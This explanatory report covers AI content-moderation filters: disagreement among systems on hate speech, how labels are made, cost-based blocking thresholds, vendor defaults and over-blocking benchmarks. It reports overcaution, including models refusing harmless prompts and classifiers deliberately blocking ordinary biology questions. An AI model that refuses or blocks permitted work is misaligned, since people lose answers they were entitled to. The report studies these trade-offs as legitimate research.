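Translating one company's results into another's scale can hide important differences. To compare filters, *LionGuard 2* maps OpenAI's categories onto its own scheme, which has two levels for some harms. It puts hate at level 1 and threatening hate at level 2. But it puts both sexual content and sexual content involving minors at level 2, and it combines violence and graphic violence into a single category.

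### The same sentences in seven systems

The largest comparison of these systems, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), covers hate speech. The researchers assembled 958,500 hateful sentences, 7,668 for each of 125 groups. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named a group, and continued with a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most also had one of 70 endings, which ranged from mild hostility to specific calls for violence. The paper reports 55 hostile phrases, but the total is correct only with 54. The researchers also wrote almost 380,000 positive and neutral sentences to test for false alarms.

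They ran the sentences through seven systems. Two were moderation services, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and one was Google's Perspective API. The other four were general-purpose language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The researchers asked these models to rate the text from 1 to 10 and decide whether to flag it.

The average score for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Mistral's scores were nearly all high, and the middle half fell within a range of 0.014. For OpenAI's moderation service, that range was 0.747, so its score depended much more on the sentence.

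The gaps varied with the target. The table gives six of the systems' average scores for hateful sentences about "woke people" and about Christians.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

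Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different measures. OpenAI's and Mistral's scores express confidence, while the prompt to the general-purpose models set a severity scale on which 5 meant moderate hate speech and 10 meant extreme, so a 0.5 from OpenAI and a 0.5 from Claude mean different things. Perspective API measures toxicity, which Fasching and Lelkes treated as hate speech. The averages alone can't show how much the systems disagree about the content.

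Comparisons within a single system avoid this problem. For the same hostile phrases, OpenAI's score was almost 0.4 higher when the target was Christians than when it was "woke people", while Mistral's was less than 0.03 higher. OpenAI's policy may explain part of its gap, since its grounds for hate include religion but not political outlook. Across all seven systems, average scores were highest for groups defined by sexual orientation, race and gender, and lowest for interest groups such as animal rights activists.

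The systems also flagged content at different scores. The results suggest that OpenAI's undisclosed cut-off for hate speech is about 0.40, whereas Mistral's service flags it above 0.629. Only OpenAI would therefore flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both. The general-purpose models had no fixed cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, flagged sentences about Christians at about 0.4 but sentences with anti-Black slurs only above 0.6.

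The systems disagreed most clearly over sentences that combined a slur with praise, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was against Black people, Claude scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude seems to have treated the slur itself as hateful, while OpenAI's classifier seems to have given more weight to the positive sentiment. Mistral's moderation service scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, even though "white nationalists" is not a slur.

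Random variation does not fully explain these differences. In a preliminary test with ten differently worded prompts, each general-purpose model gave very consistent answers, but the models disagreed with one another. The test sentences were artificial and in English, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers had no human ratings of the sentences, so the study can show that the systems disagree but not which one is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, they are now comparing the results with people's judgements.

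### Where the labels come from

People disagree about hate speech as well. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research that found annotators' judgements depend on their backgrounds and the groups they belong to. Language models' biases come instead from their training data and what their developers trained them to do.

Disagreement among annotators affects the scores of any classifier trained on their labels. Suppose that six out of ten annotators call a certain kind of joke hateful. A classifier trained on all their labels should ideally give such jokes a score of about 0.6. That score would look like classifier uncertainty, but more training examples wouldn't remove it, because the annotators are divided. If the provider kept only the majority label, the classifier would learn to score these jokes close to 1, even though four in ten annotators disagreed.

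OpenAI has published the fullest account of how it keeps labels consistent. Markov and colleagues at the company found that vague instructions forced annotators to rely on their own judgement, which produced inconsistent labels. The company therefore wrote detailed definitions with many examples. It also held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases and texts on which outside annotators and its own auditors disagreed, and then revised the instructions. Dividing categories into levels of severity also reduced disagreement, perhaps because annotators no longer had to give the same label to a call to kill all members of a group and a claim that they are dishonest.

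In each category, the auditors checked ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model scored as more than 50% likely to be harmful. They did not sample at random because nearly all the texts were harmless. To find other mistakes, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to grade the other. Auditors then checked a sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample was wrong, annotators relabelled all the texts with mismatches.

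In these audits, the auditor's label counted as correct. The procedure makes annotators apply OpenAI's rules consistently, which is useful for training a classifier, but it can't show whether other people would agree with the rules. For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence under OpenAI's rules, but Markov and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unobjectionable in fiction.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) refers readers to the 2022 paper for details of the labelling and does not report how often annotators agreed. It does report the classifier's performance in each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all possible cut-offs, with 1 being perfect. Scores are lower for the more serious categories than for the general ones: 0.711 for threatening hate against 0.790 for hate, and 0.637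 for threatening harassment against 0.832 for harassment. The severity of harassment may be harder to classify than its presence. But the measure also tends to be lower for rarer content, so the gap may be partly due to how few threatening examples the test contained.

Microsoft has published a comparison of human and automated grades, though for its testing tool rather than the filter. For each type of harm, human labellers and a language model graded 500 English texts from 0 to 7, along with 500 items involving images. Microsoft reports a high rate of approximate matches for sexual content and self-harm and a lower rate for hate and violence, but gives no figures. The instructions for the people and the model had also come to differ, most of all for hate. The loosest definition of a match allowed a difference of two levels, so a text that a person graded 3 (low) and the model graded 5 (medium)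 would count as a match, even though Azure's default setting shows text graded 3 and blocks text graded 5.

Microsoft defines the terms for its filter without saying who labelled the training examples or how often the labellers agreed. The AWS and Google Cloud guides to their filter settings do not describe the labelling at all.

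## How a blocking threshold is chosen

Someone has to choose the score or severity grade at which a filter blocks content. Lowering this threshold blocks more harmful content but also more harmless content, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose that a classifier estimates the probability p that a text is harmful, and that the estimate is accurate. Let C_over be the cost of blocking a harmless text and C_under the cost of letting a harmful one through. If the filter blocks the text, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. If it lets the text through, the expected cost is p × C_under. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

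p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

and rearranging gives the cut-off:

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

The threshold depends only on how bad it is to miss harmful content relative to blocking harmless content, so neither mistake has to be measured on its own. If the two are equally bad, the filter should block anything more likely than not to be harmful. The threshold falls to a 10% probability of harm if a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, and rises to 80% if a wrongful block is four times as bad as a miss.

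A classifier might give the novelist's stabbing scene a 30% probability of being harmful. On a service for adult writers, letting harmful text through might be twice as bad as wrongly blocking harmless text. The cut-off would then be 33%, and the scene would go through. On a homework app for children, letting harmful text through might be nine times as bad, which would lower the cut-off to 10%, and the filter should block the scene.

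The rule assumes that the filter can only block a request or let it through. If the filter can instead send a doubtful request to a weaker model, a false alarm does less damage, so it makes sense to intervene at a lower probability.

A developer choosing a blocking threshold needs to know how likely a text with a given score is to be harmful in the service's own traffic, which a raw score may not show. If developers train and calibrate a classifier on a set in which half the examples are harmful, a score of 0.99 means that a harmful text is 99 times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. If only 0.5% of live traffic is harmful, harmless texts outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. The odds that a text scoring 0.99 is harmful are then 99 to 199, a probability of about 33%. A developer who read the score as a 99% probability and blocked these texts would block about two harmless texts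 for every harmful one.

### Why the cut-off should fall as severity rises

The more severe the harm, the more damage the filter does by missing it, so the filter can block at a lower estimated probability that the content is harmful. The values this table assigns to errors are invented, but the cut-offs are calculated from them.

| Content | Cost of a miss, if a wrongful block costs 1 | Block when the probability exceeds |
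|---|---|---|
| Mild rudeness | 0.05 | 95% |
| Graphic violence | 4 | 20% |
| Instructions for suicide | 99 | 1% |

Google Cloud's default method differs from the cost rule because either score alone can trigger a block. Suppose a developer blocks only high grades. Google's method would block a rude joke with a 90% probability, if the filter grades that as high, but the cost rule would not. Google's method would also block a text with a 0.1% chance of containing instructions for suicide if the severity grade was high, while the cost rule would let it through because 0.1% is below the 1% cut-off.

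Google's filter can also let through content that the cost rule would block. A violent passage with a 50% probability and medium grades on both scales would pass, although the cost rule would block it at any probability above 20%. Google's method never combines the two scores, so two medium scores count for no more than one.

Azure customers cannot choose how certain the classifier must be before it assigns a severity level. They can still roughly follow the cost rule by setting stricter blocking thresholds for categories in which a miss would do more damage.

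### What one more catch costs

Even a small false positive rate can produce many wrongful blocks when nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 5,000 are harmful. Its filter has a strict setting, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and a loose setting, with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Strict | Loose | Difference |
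|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 4,500 | 3,750 | 750 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 500 | 1,250 | −750 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 19,900 | 4,975 | 14,925 |
| Precision | 18% | 43% | |

Moving from the loose to the strict setting catches 750 more harmful prompts but wrongly blocks 14,925 more harmless ones, or about 20 for each extra catch. The strict setting is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a wrongful block. The cost rule leads to the same result. Of the 15,675 prompts that only the strict setting blocks, 750 (4.8%) are harmful, and a 4.8% cut-off corresponds to treating a miss as about 20 times as bad as a wrongful block.

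The number of wrongful blocks for each extra harmful prompt caught depends heavily on the base rate, the share of prompts that are harmful. If 5% of prompts were harmful, moving from the looser to the stricter of the same two settings would add about two wrongful blocks per extra catch. If only 0.05% were harmful, it would add about 200. A threshold that suits a forum full of abuse could be far too strict for an office assistant, even if the filter's recall and false positive rate were identical in both.

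### Who pays for the mistakes

A wrongful block mostly harms the user, who loses an answer, spends time rewording the question, or sometimes goes without urgently needed help. The business that built the application may lose a customer and may also pay for the blocked request. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, when the filter blocks a prompt or a response, Microsoft charges customers for both the check and the model's work.

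When a filter fails to block dangerous content, it often harms people who never used the service, such as the target of a threat or the victims of an attack. In self-harm cases, it harms the user and the user's family. The provider may also face a lawsuit, an investigation or bad publicity, whereas a wrongful block rarely makes the news. The provider therefore has a reason to block more than its users would like.

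For example, users might consider a miss four times as bad as a wrongful block, while the provider, which feels less of the users' frustration, considers it 40 times as bad. With the break-even ratio of about 20 in the example above, the users would want the loose setting and the provider the strict one. But a provider that ignores harm to strangers, because they are unlikely to trace that harm to its product, will set the threshold too loosely.

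Providers that over-block can lose some customers to competitors. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because its safeguards kept intervening. His customers could switch models easily, but an employee whose company has chosen a single assistant has less influence on the provider.

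### Setting a limit on false positives

Many organisations cannot quantify the harm from content that a filter misses, but they do know how many false alarms they can handle. They can set that number as a limit and look for the filter that catches the most harmful content within it. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare its own classifier with seven other models. The classifier, which the AI company Reflection has released for anyone to download, gives each message a score between 0 and 1 in 14 harm categories. It is meant to help staff review logged conversations, so a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time but does not deprive a user of an answer.

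The test set contained 3,195 requests (1,479 harmful) and 4,338 responses (1,040 harmful). For each model, the researchers found the lowest cut-off that flagged no more than 5% of the safe items, and counted how many harmful items scored above it. Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and 93.2% of the harmful responses. The next best models in the main comparison caught 66.1% of the harmful requests and 65.7% of the harmful responses.

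The ranking depended on the performance measure. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated at each model's default setting. All figures are for requests.

| Model | F1 | Safe requests flagged by default | Harmful requests caught at 5% limit | Harmful requests caught at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
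| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

DeepSeek's general-purpose model almost equals Iris on F1 and at the 10% limit, but at 5% it catches fewer than half the harmful requests. The researchers attribute such drops to the way reasoning models score text. After working through a case, these models tend to give scores near 0 or 1, indicating near certainty. Many harmful and harmless requests therefore have nearly the same score, and a cut-off that lets the harmless ones through also lets through many harmful ones. Less reasoning sometimes helped. Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit on its low-effort setting, compared with 66.1% at high effort, but still caught fewer than Iris.

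The comparison probably favours Iris. Ovalle and colleagues trained it on the policy they used to label the test, while the other models were given that policy in the prompt, except for one that used its own. AI judges, not people, labelled the responses. The researchers also chose each cut-off on the test items, but when they repeated the comparison with separate items, no model's result at the 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 percentage points.

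A 5% limit on the false positive rate would be very loose for a filter that blocks live traffic. If the test results held for the million prompts in the earlier example, Iris would catch 3,930 harmful prompts and flag up to 49,750 harmless ones. Raising the limit to 10% would catch 500 more harmful prompts, with about 100 extra false alarms for each. On the test set, where nearly half the requests are harmful, the same change adds more catches than false alarms. The false positive rate would probably be lower in real use than in the test, which deliberately includes borderline but harmless requests. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to start from the default cut-off of 0.5 and choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations.

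They also let users set a separate cut-off for each category, which might be useful. In their results, Iris caught 87.5% of requests about fraud but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons when it used one cut-off for all requests. Missing a request about chemical weapons can do far more damage, so under the cost rule that category would have a lower cut-off, even if this flagged more requests from chemistry students.

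### Rare and extreme harms

Setting a threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a wrongful block is difficult for biological weapons. If a miss were a million times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter would have to block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. No classifier can estimate such small probabilities reliably, and the filter might block many ordinary questions about viruses. The harm of a miss is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the answer would help an attacker and whether something else would stop the attack.

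Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5's launch settings blocked almost all biology queries as a precaution, because misuse could be catastrophic. It describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed that margin. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Professional researchers gained much less, because Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The improvement came partly from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, which can reduce wrongful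 blocks without letting more harmful content through. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally caught risky requests, but does not give the classifier's recall.

The company has published more precise figures for an earlier system, which screens for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version wrongly blocked an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and increased computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, says these drawbacks limited how widely the company could use that version.

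The newer version wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless queries, or about 500 per million, down from about 3,800, and adds about 1% to computing costs. Anthropic measured the rate of wrongful blocks over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but calculated the computing cost for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

Most of the saving in computing power comes from checking in two stages. A small program called a probe screens every exchange by reading the model's internal calculations, which takes little extra computing because the model performs them anyway. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier examines it. A false alarm from the probe uses a little computing time but doesn't interrupt the user, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold much lower than that of a filter that blocks immediately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the complete system needs 40 times less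 computing power than using the powerful classifier on every exchange.

These figures don't apply to the Fable models, which have broader classifiers and a deliberate safety margin. Axios reported in September 2026 that biology and medical questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The biology figure probably refers to the August update, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that it kept Fable 5's biological safeguards. A percentage reduction also gives little indication of how many harmless requests the classifiers still block.

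In cybersecurity, Anthropic has moved the threshold both ways. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. This fits the cost rule, since a missed attack does more harm when the model can give the attacker more help. Anthropic still reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but more interventions than for Opus 5, a less capable model.

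Diverting requests to a weaker model reduces the harm from wrongful blocks but doesn't eliminate it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which the safeguards reduced Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a separate test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for those the safeguards diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of the gap. Both tests contain far more specialised work than most people bring to a chatbot.

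Anthropic can be less strict with users it has vetted. Biomedical and cybersecurity organisations can apply for Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A question about growing a virus is less likely to be malicious if it comes from a verified vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account. Vetting lowers the probability of harm, so the filter can allow the question even though a malicious one would be just as serious if it got through.

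### Default settings

Most developers who use a cloud provider's filter do not have to choose a threshold, because the provider supplies a default. Microsoft's default blocks text of medium severity or higher and images of low severity or higher. Google's default in 2024 was "Block some", which blocks content with a medium or high probability of being harmful, but for Gemini 2.5 and later models the default is "Off".

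The main list of settings in Google Cloud's guide gives "off" as the default for the newer models, but the instructions for one way of calling the service still give medium, apparently left over from the old policy. A developer who relied on those instructions might believe that a filter was running when it was not.

The base-rate arithmetic somewhat supports Google's view that its newer models are safe enough without the filters. If a model declines most harmful requests, few of its answers will be harmful, and a filter will wrongly block many harmless answers for each harmful one it catches. But this argument depends on the model rarely failing, so it is weaker for applications whose users regularly seek harmful content. It is also weaker for harms so serious that even rare failures matter.

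When a developer turns the filter off, Google Cloud returns no safety scores, so the developer cannot see how many answers the filter would have blocked, information needed to reconsider the decision. A scores-only setting provides this information without blocking answers, but access to it is restricted.

Microsoft's customers may also have less protection than the default suggests. According to the guide to Microsoft's older portal, customers can switch off filtering for models on serverless endpoints, where they pay for use without running their own machines. Microsoft also warns that no filter runs when a customer reaches such a model through a programming interface other than the standard one, unless the customer adds a filter separately.

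### Exceptions for lawyers and investigators

A filter that suits most office workers can prevent others from doing their jobs. A lawyer may need a summary of threatening messages, and a social worker may need to analyse an account of abuse. In these cases a wrongful block seriously disrupts their work, while letting the material through often does little additional harm because it already exists and the reader expects it.

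Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Microsoft's assistant, has a setting that lets administrators configure protection against harmful content. Microsoft's guide for administrators lists investigation, law enforcement, legal review and social work as suitable uses. Asböck reports in *Admins can configure harmful content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Microsoft finished introducing the setting in September 2025 and that it is off until an administrator enables it.

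The administrator creates a group of employees who need the setting and applies a policy that lets them turn off content protection in Copilot Chat. Protection is on at the start of every conversation. If an employee turns it off, Copilot can discuss sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, and the employee can only turn protection back on by starting a new conversation. Safeguards for images, copyright and biosecurity stay on, as do those against hidden instructions in documents.

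The setting has no intermediate level, so an investigator who needs to read racist messages must also accept unfiltered sexual and self-harm content. A separate threshold for each category would be closer to the cost rule. Microsoft also warns that the unfiltered responses may violate its own code of conduct for AI services. Its guide for administrators says that the default filters stay on for agents, but its guide for users says that the setting covers agents too.

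The table compares who can change the defaults.

| Product | Default | Who can change it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure text models | Block from medium severity | The customer | Turning filters off required approval for Azure OpenAI models in early 2025 |
| Google's developer service, Gemini 2.5 and later | Off | The developer | Child-safety blocks stay on |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 2.5 and later | Off | The customer | Filters for CSAM and sensitive personal information stay on |
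| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | On | The user, if an administrator allows it | Applies to one conversation at a time |
| Claude Fable | On | No user; vetted organisations can apply for Mythos | Anthropic decides who qualifies |

### China's numerical limits

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), limits both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals by generative AI services offered to the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the government's system for registering these services.

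The main text requires at least 90% of the model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting the overthrow of the state to infringing copyright. It also requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal or "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. According to an appendix of reference methods, the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

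The questions that the model should answer must cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. A model that avoided politics altogether would therefore risk failing the test. This is an unusual safeguard against over-blocking, but it does not protect all political speech, because whoever writes the test also decides which questions the model should refuse.

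The limits apply to the model, not to an external filter. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any further processing, and the test counts the model's own refusals. Services must also use keywords, classification models or other means to detect harmful input from users, but that requirement includes no error rate. A service could therefore pass the refusal test and still over-block if its external filter is too strict.

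The test can also pass a model that is slightly over the limit. Assessors may use as few as 300 questions of each kind, in which case the limit allows up to 15 wrongful refusals. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of such questions in the long run would pass about one time in ten.

The 5% limit is also a poor guide to everyday use. If a model wrongly refused 5% of the harmless prompts in the earlier example and correctly refused 95% of the harmful ones, it would refuse 49,750 harmless prompts and 4,750 harmful ones. Most ordinary prompts are much less sensitive than the test questions, so a model that just passed would probably refuse a smaller share of harmless prompts in everyday use. Unlike the cost rule, the standard gives every question within a test equal weight, so helping a terrorist counts no more than any other failure to refuse.

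## What filters block by mistake and what they miss

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 texts that broke or respected a published rule. The guardrails included Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and two of OpenAI's moderation models. Most of the others were guard models that anyone can download.

The researchers took their rules from more than 150 policy documents, such as social networks' terms for users, companies' codes of conduct, the EU's AI Act and guidance for banks and lawyers. For each rule, a language model with weak safeguards wrote texts that broke it. In most cases, a model then made the smallest changes that would give the text a harmless purpose, such as education or satire. An advertisement for a fake investment might become a warning about one. About half the texts were harmless but looked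 much like the harmful ones.

The table shows average results for posts in the style of Instagram and X. WildGuard is a free guard model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Guardrail | Recall, Instagram | False positive rate, Instagram | Recall, X | False positive rate, X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 12.1% | 3.3% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 26.6% | 8.0% | 29.1% | 8.7% |
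| OpenAI, newer model | 13.1% | Unclear | 16.2% | Unclear |
| WildGuard | 85.5% | 37.9% | 84.8% | 38.6% |

OpenAI's false positive rates are unclear because the paper gives the same figures for OpenAI's older and newer models in almost every category, although the models' recall differs. One set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

On the Instagram posts, Azure missed about seven in eight harmful texts and Amazon missed nearly three in four. WildGuard caught most of the harmful texts but also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. Some of this gap may come from the thresholds, because Kang and colleagues tested each guardrail only at its default settings. Azure's default lets through everything Microsoft grades as low severity, including many stereotypes and general insults.

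The commercial services differed even more by subject.

| Rules tested | Azure recall | Amazon recall | OpenAI recall (newer model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Instagram | 20.2% | 45.3% | 41.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.8% | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.1% |
| Education | 1.8% | 43.9% | 3.7% |
| Law | 0.3% | 33.1% | 4.8% |

None of Azure's four harm categories covers insider trading or forged evidence, so its filter would miss them at any threshold. Amazon's "misconduct" category is broader, which probably explains its better results. But all three companies have a category for hate speech, and their filters still missed more than half of it.

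Guardrails generally did better on whole conversations than on single requests, at least for code and cybersecurity. Newer versions did not always improve on older ones. Meta's LlamaGuard series covered more kinds of harm with each release, but its F1 score for hate speech on Instagram fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4.

These error rates come from texts written by language models, not from ordinary chatbot traffic. A text counted as harmful if a model had written it to break a rule. For finance, the researchers also reworded the harmful requests to sound well-meaning, which made them unusually hard to catch. In the test described earlier, which used Microsoft's own four categories and grading, Hu and colleagues measured a recall of 35% for Azure. Both tests suggest that Azure's default setting misses most of the harmful text researchers run through it. Misses increase further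 when people deliberately try to evade the filter.

### Three sources of error

Microsoft would have to write a new rule for Azure's filter to catch insider trading, but it could address the hate speech the filter misses by improving its classifier or changing the threshold. Other errors arise after the filter has made the right decision.

| Source of the error | What goes wrong | Effect of a stricter threshold |
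|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The score or grade is wrong under the company's own policy | Catches some missed content but blocks more harmless content |
| Policy | The rules leave out a harm, or forbid something acceptable | Cannot catch a harm that has no category, and makes over-blocking worse |
| Response to a flag | The service does nothing, or does the wrong thing, after a correct flag | Produces more flags but does not change what follows |

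Any of these errors could affect the novelist's stabbing scene. If Microsoft's policy treats the scene as low severity and the filter grades it as medium, the classifier is wrong. If a writing app forbids all violence, the filter may apply the rule correctly and still block a legitimate novel. If the filter correctly flags a graphic passage for review but the company suspends the novelist's account, the mistake is in the response.

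Most benchmarks do not separate these errors. Researchers compare the filter's decision with a label based on their own policy, so a "miss" may be a classifier error or a difference between their policy and the filter's. Benchmarks also tend to check only whether the filter flagged the content, so they cannot detect a bad response to the flag.

### Do models apply the rule they are given?

A guard model that receives a policy with each text should change its decisions when the policy changes. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this with four general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave each model the same texts under three separate criteria and checked whether its answers changed when they should.

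The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, without telling it the criteria. They then used fixed formulas to turn the scores into labels, which served as the correct answers.

| Criterion | When a text counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Appearance | Offensive wording scores above 2 |
| Intention | Harmful subject and approval both score above 3, and approval exceeds neutrality by more than 2 |
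| Demonstration | Harmful subject scores above 3, and practical steps or vivid detail scores above 4 |

The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion, because it contains no instructions. Llama marked it unsafe under both. It also marked a question about which piracy websites to avoid as unsafe under the demonstration criterion, apparently because of the subject.

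Such mistakes were common. The four models matched the original labels 90% to 94% of the time on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, but those labels combine several kinds of harm. On texts that should get different labels for intention and demonstration, the models rarely got both right.

| Model | Both labels correct on ToxicChat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% |
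| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% |

Tossing a coin for each label would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they often gave a text the same label under both criteria. On the other three collections of texts, they got both labels right 22% to 53% of the time.

Under the appearance criterion, the models flagged too many texts, including jokes, quotations and mild swearing that their instructions allowed. On news-site comments, they often missed harmful intent expressed in polite language. GPT-5.2 caught 33% of the comments that were unsafe under the intention criterion, and Gemini caught 25%. Their overall accuracy was still above 90%, because few comments were unsafe under that criterion.

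The evidence therefore suggests that models fall back on a general sense of danger, though not in every case. They distinguished appearance from intention more often than intention from demonstration. The labels are also uncertain. When five people checked 200 examples, their majority view matched the formulas in 82% of cases for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. But any two of them agreed about intention only 71% of the time, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of unclear text.

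Zhang and colleagues did not test dedicated guard models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which may follow a policy more closely. Still, when a developer rewrites a guard model's policy, the model's decisions may not change to match. The developer could test this by running the model under both the old and new policies on texts that the two treat differently.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

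To measure over-blocking, researchers need harmless prompts that resemble dangerous requests. One of the best-known sets is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues built by hand. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), which used it to test refusals. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The unsafe prompts use similar wording to ask for something harmful, so a model cannot do well by answering everything.

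Writing such prompts by hand takes time, so later researchers have used language models to produce them in bulk. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 prompts. One model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded risky, and other models checked that the results were safe.

These checks can make a benchmark too easy. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes FakeHarm, a set of alarming but harmless prompts sorted by type, including figurative language and the technical language of policy. Screening, which included a check by WildGuard, removed 53 of 2,590 figurative prompts and 3 of 765 in policy language. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, but others may have been harmless and misclassified by WildGuard. Removing the misclassified prompts would take out the kind of mistake that the benchmark is meant to find.

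The largest recent test, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), covers models' own refusals, not blocks by an external filter. It collected over 7.1 million responses from 21 downloadable models on four benchmarks. The table gives results for OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
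| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Among the harmless prompts that Llama refused was a request for help creating a website for debate, with a focus on freedom of speech.

Across all 21 models, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. The trade-off described in the previous section applies to moving the threshold of a single filter, but a better system can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Qwen did much better than Airavata on both measures, and changing Airavata's threshold could not have produced the same result.

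The figures for refusals are probably more reliable than those for unsafe answers, because the two language models used to rate the responses gave largely matching ratings for refusals of harmless prompts but differed much more on which answers were harmful. The tested models are small or fairly old, so the results do not show how often today's leading chatbots refuse harmless requests.

### Speech about identity

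Harmless text can be more likely to trigger a filter because it mentions a particular group of people. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, first released in 2024, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues tested five moderation services and found that the services wrongly flagged speech related to nine identity groups more often than other speech. The reasons for flagging followed stereotypes. For example, the services were more likely to flag text about disability for self-harm or health reasons, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful.

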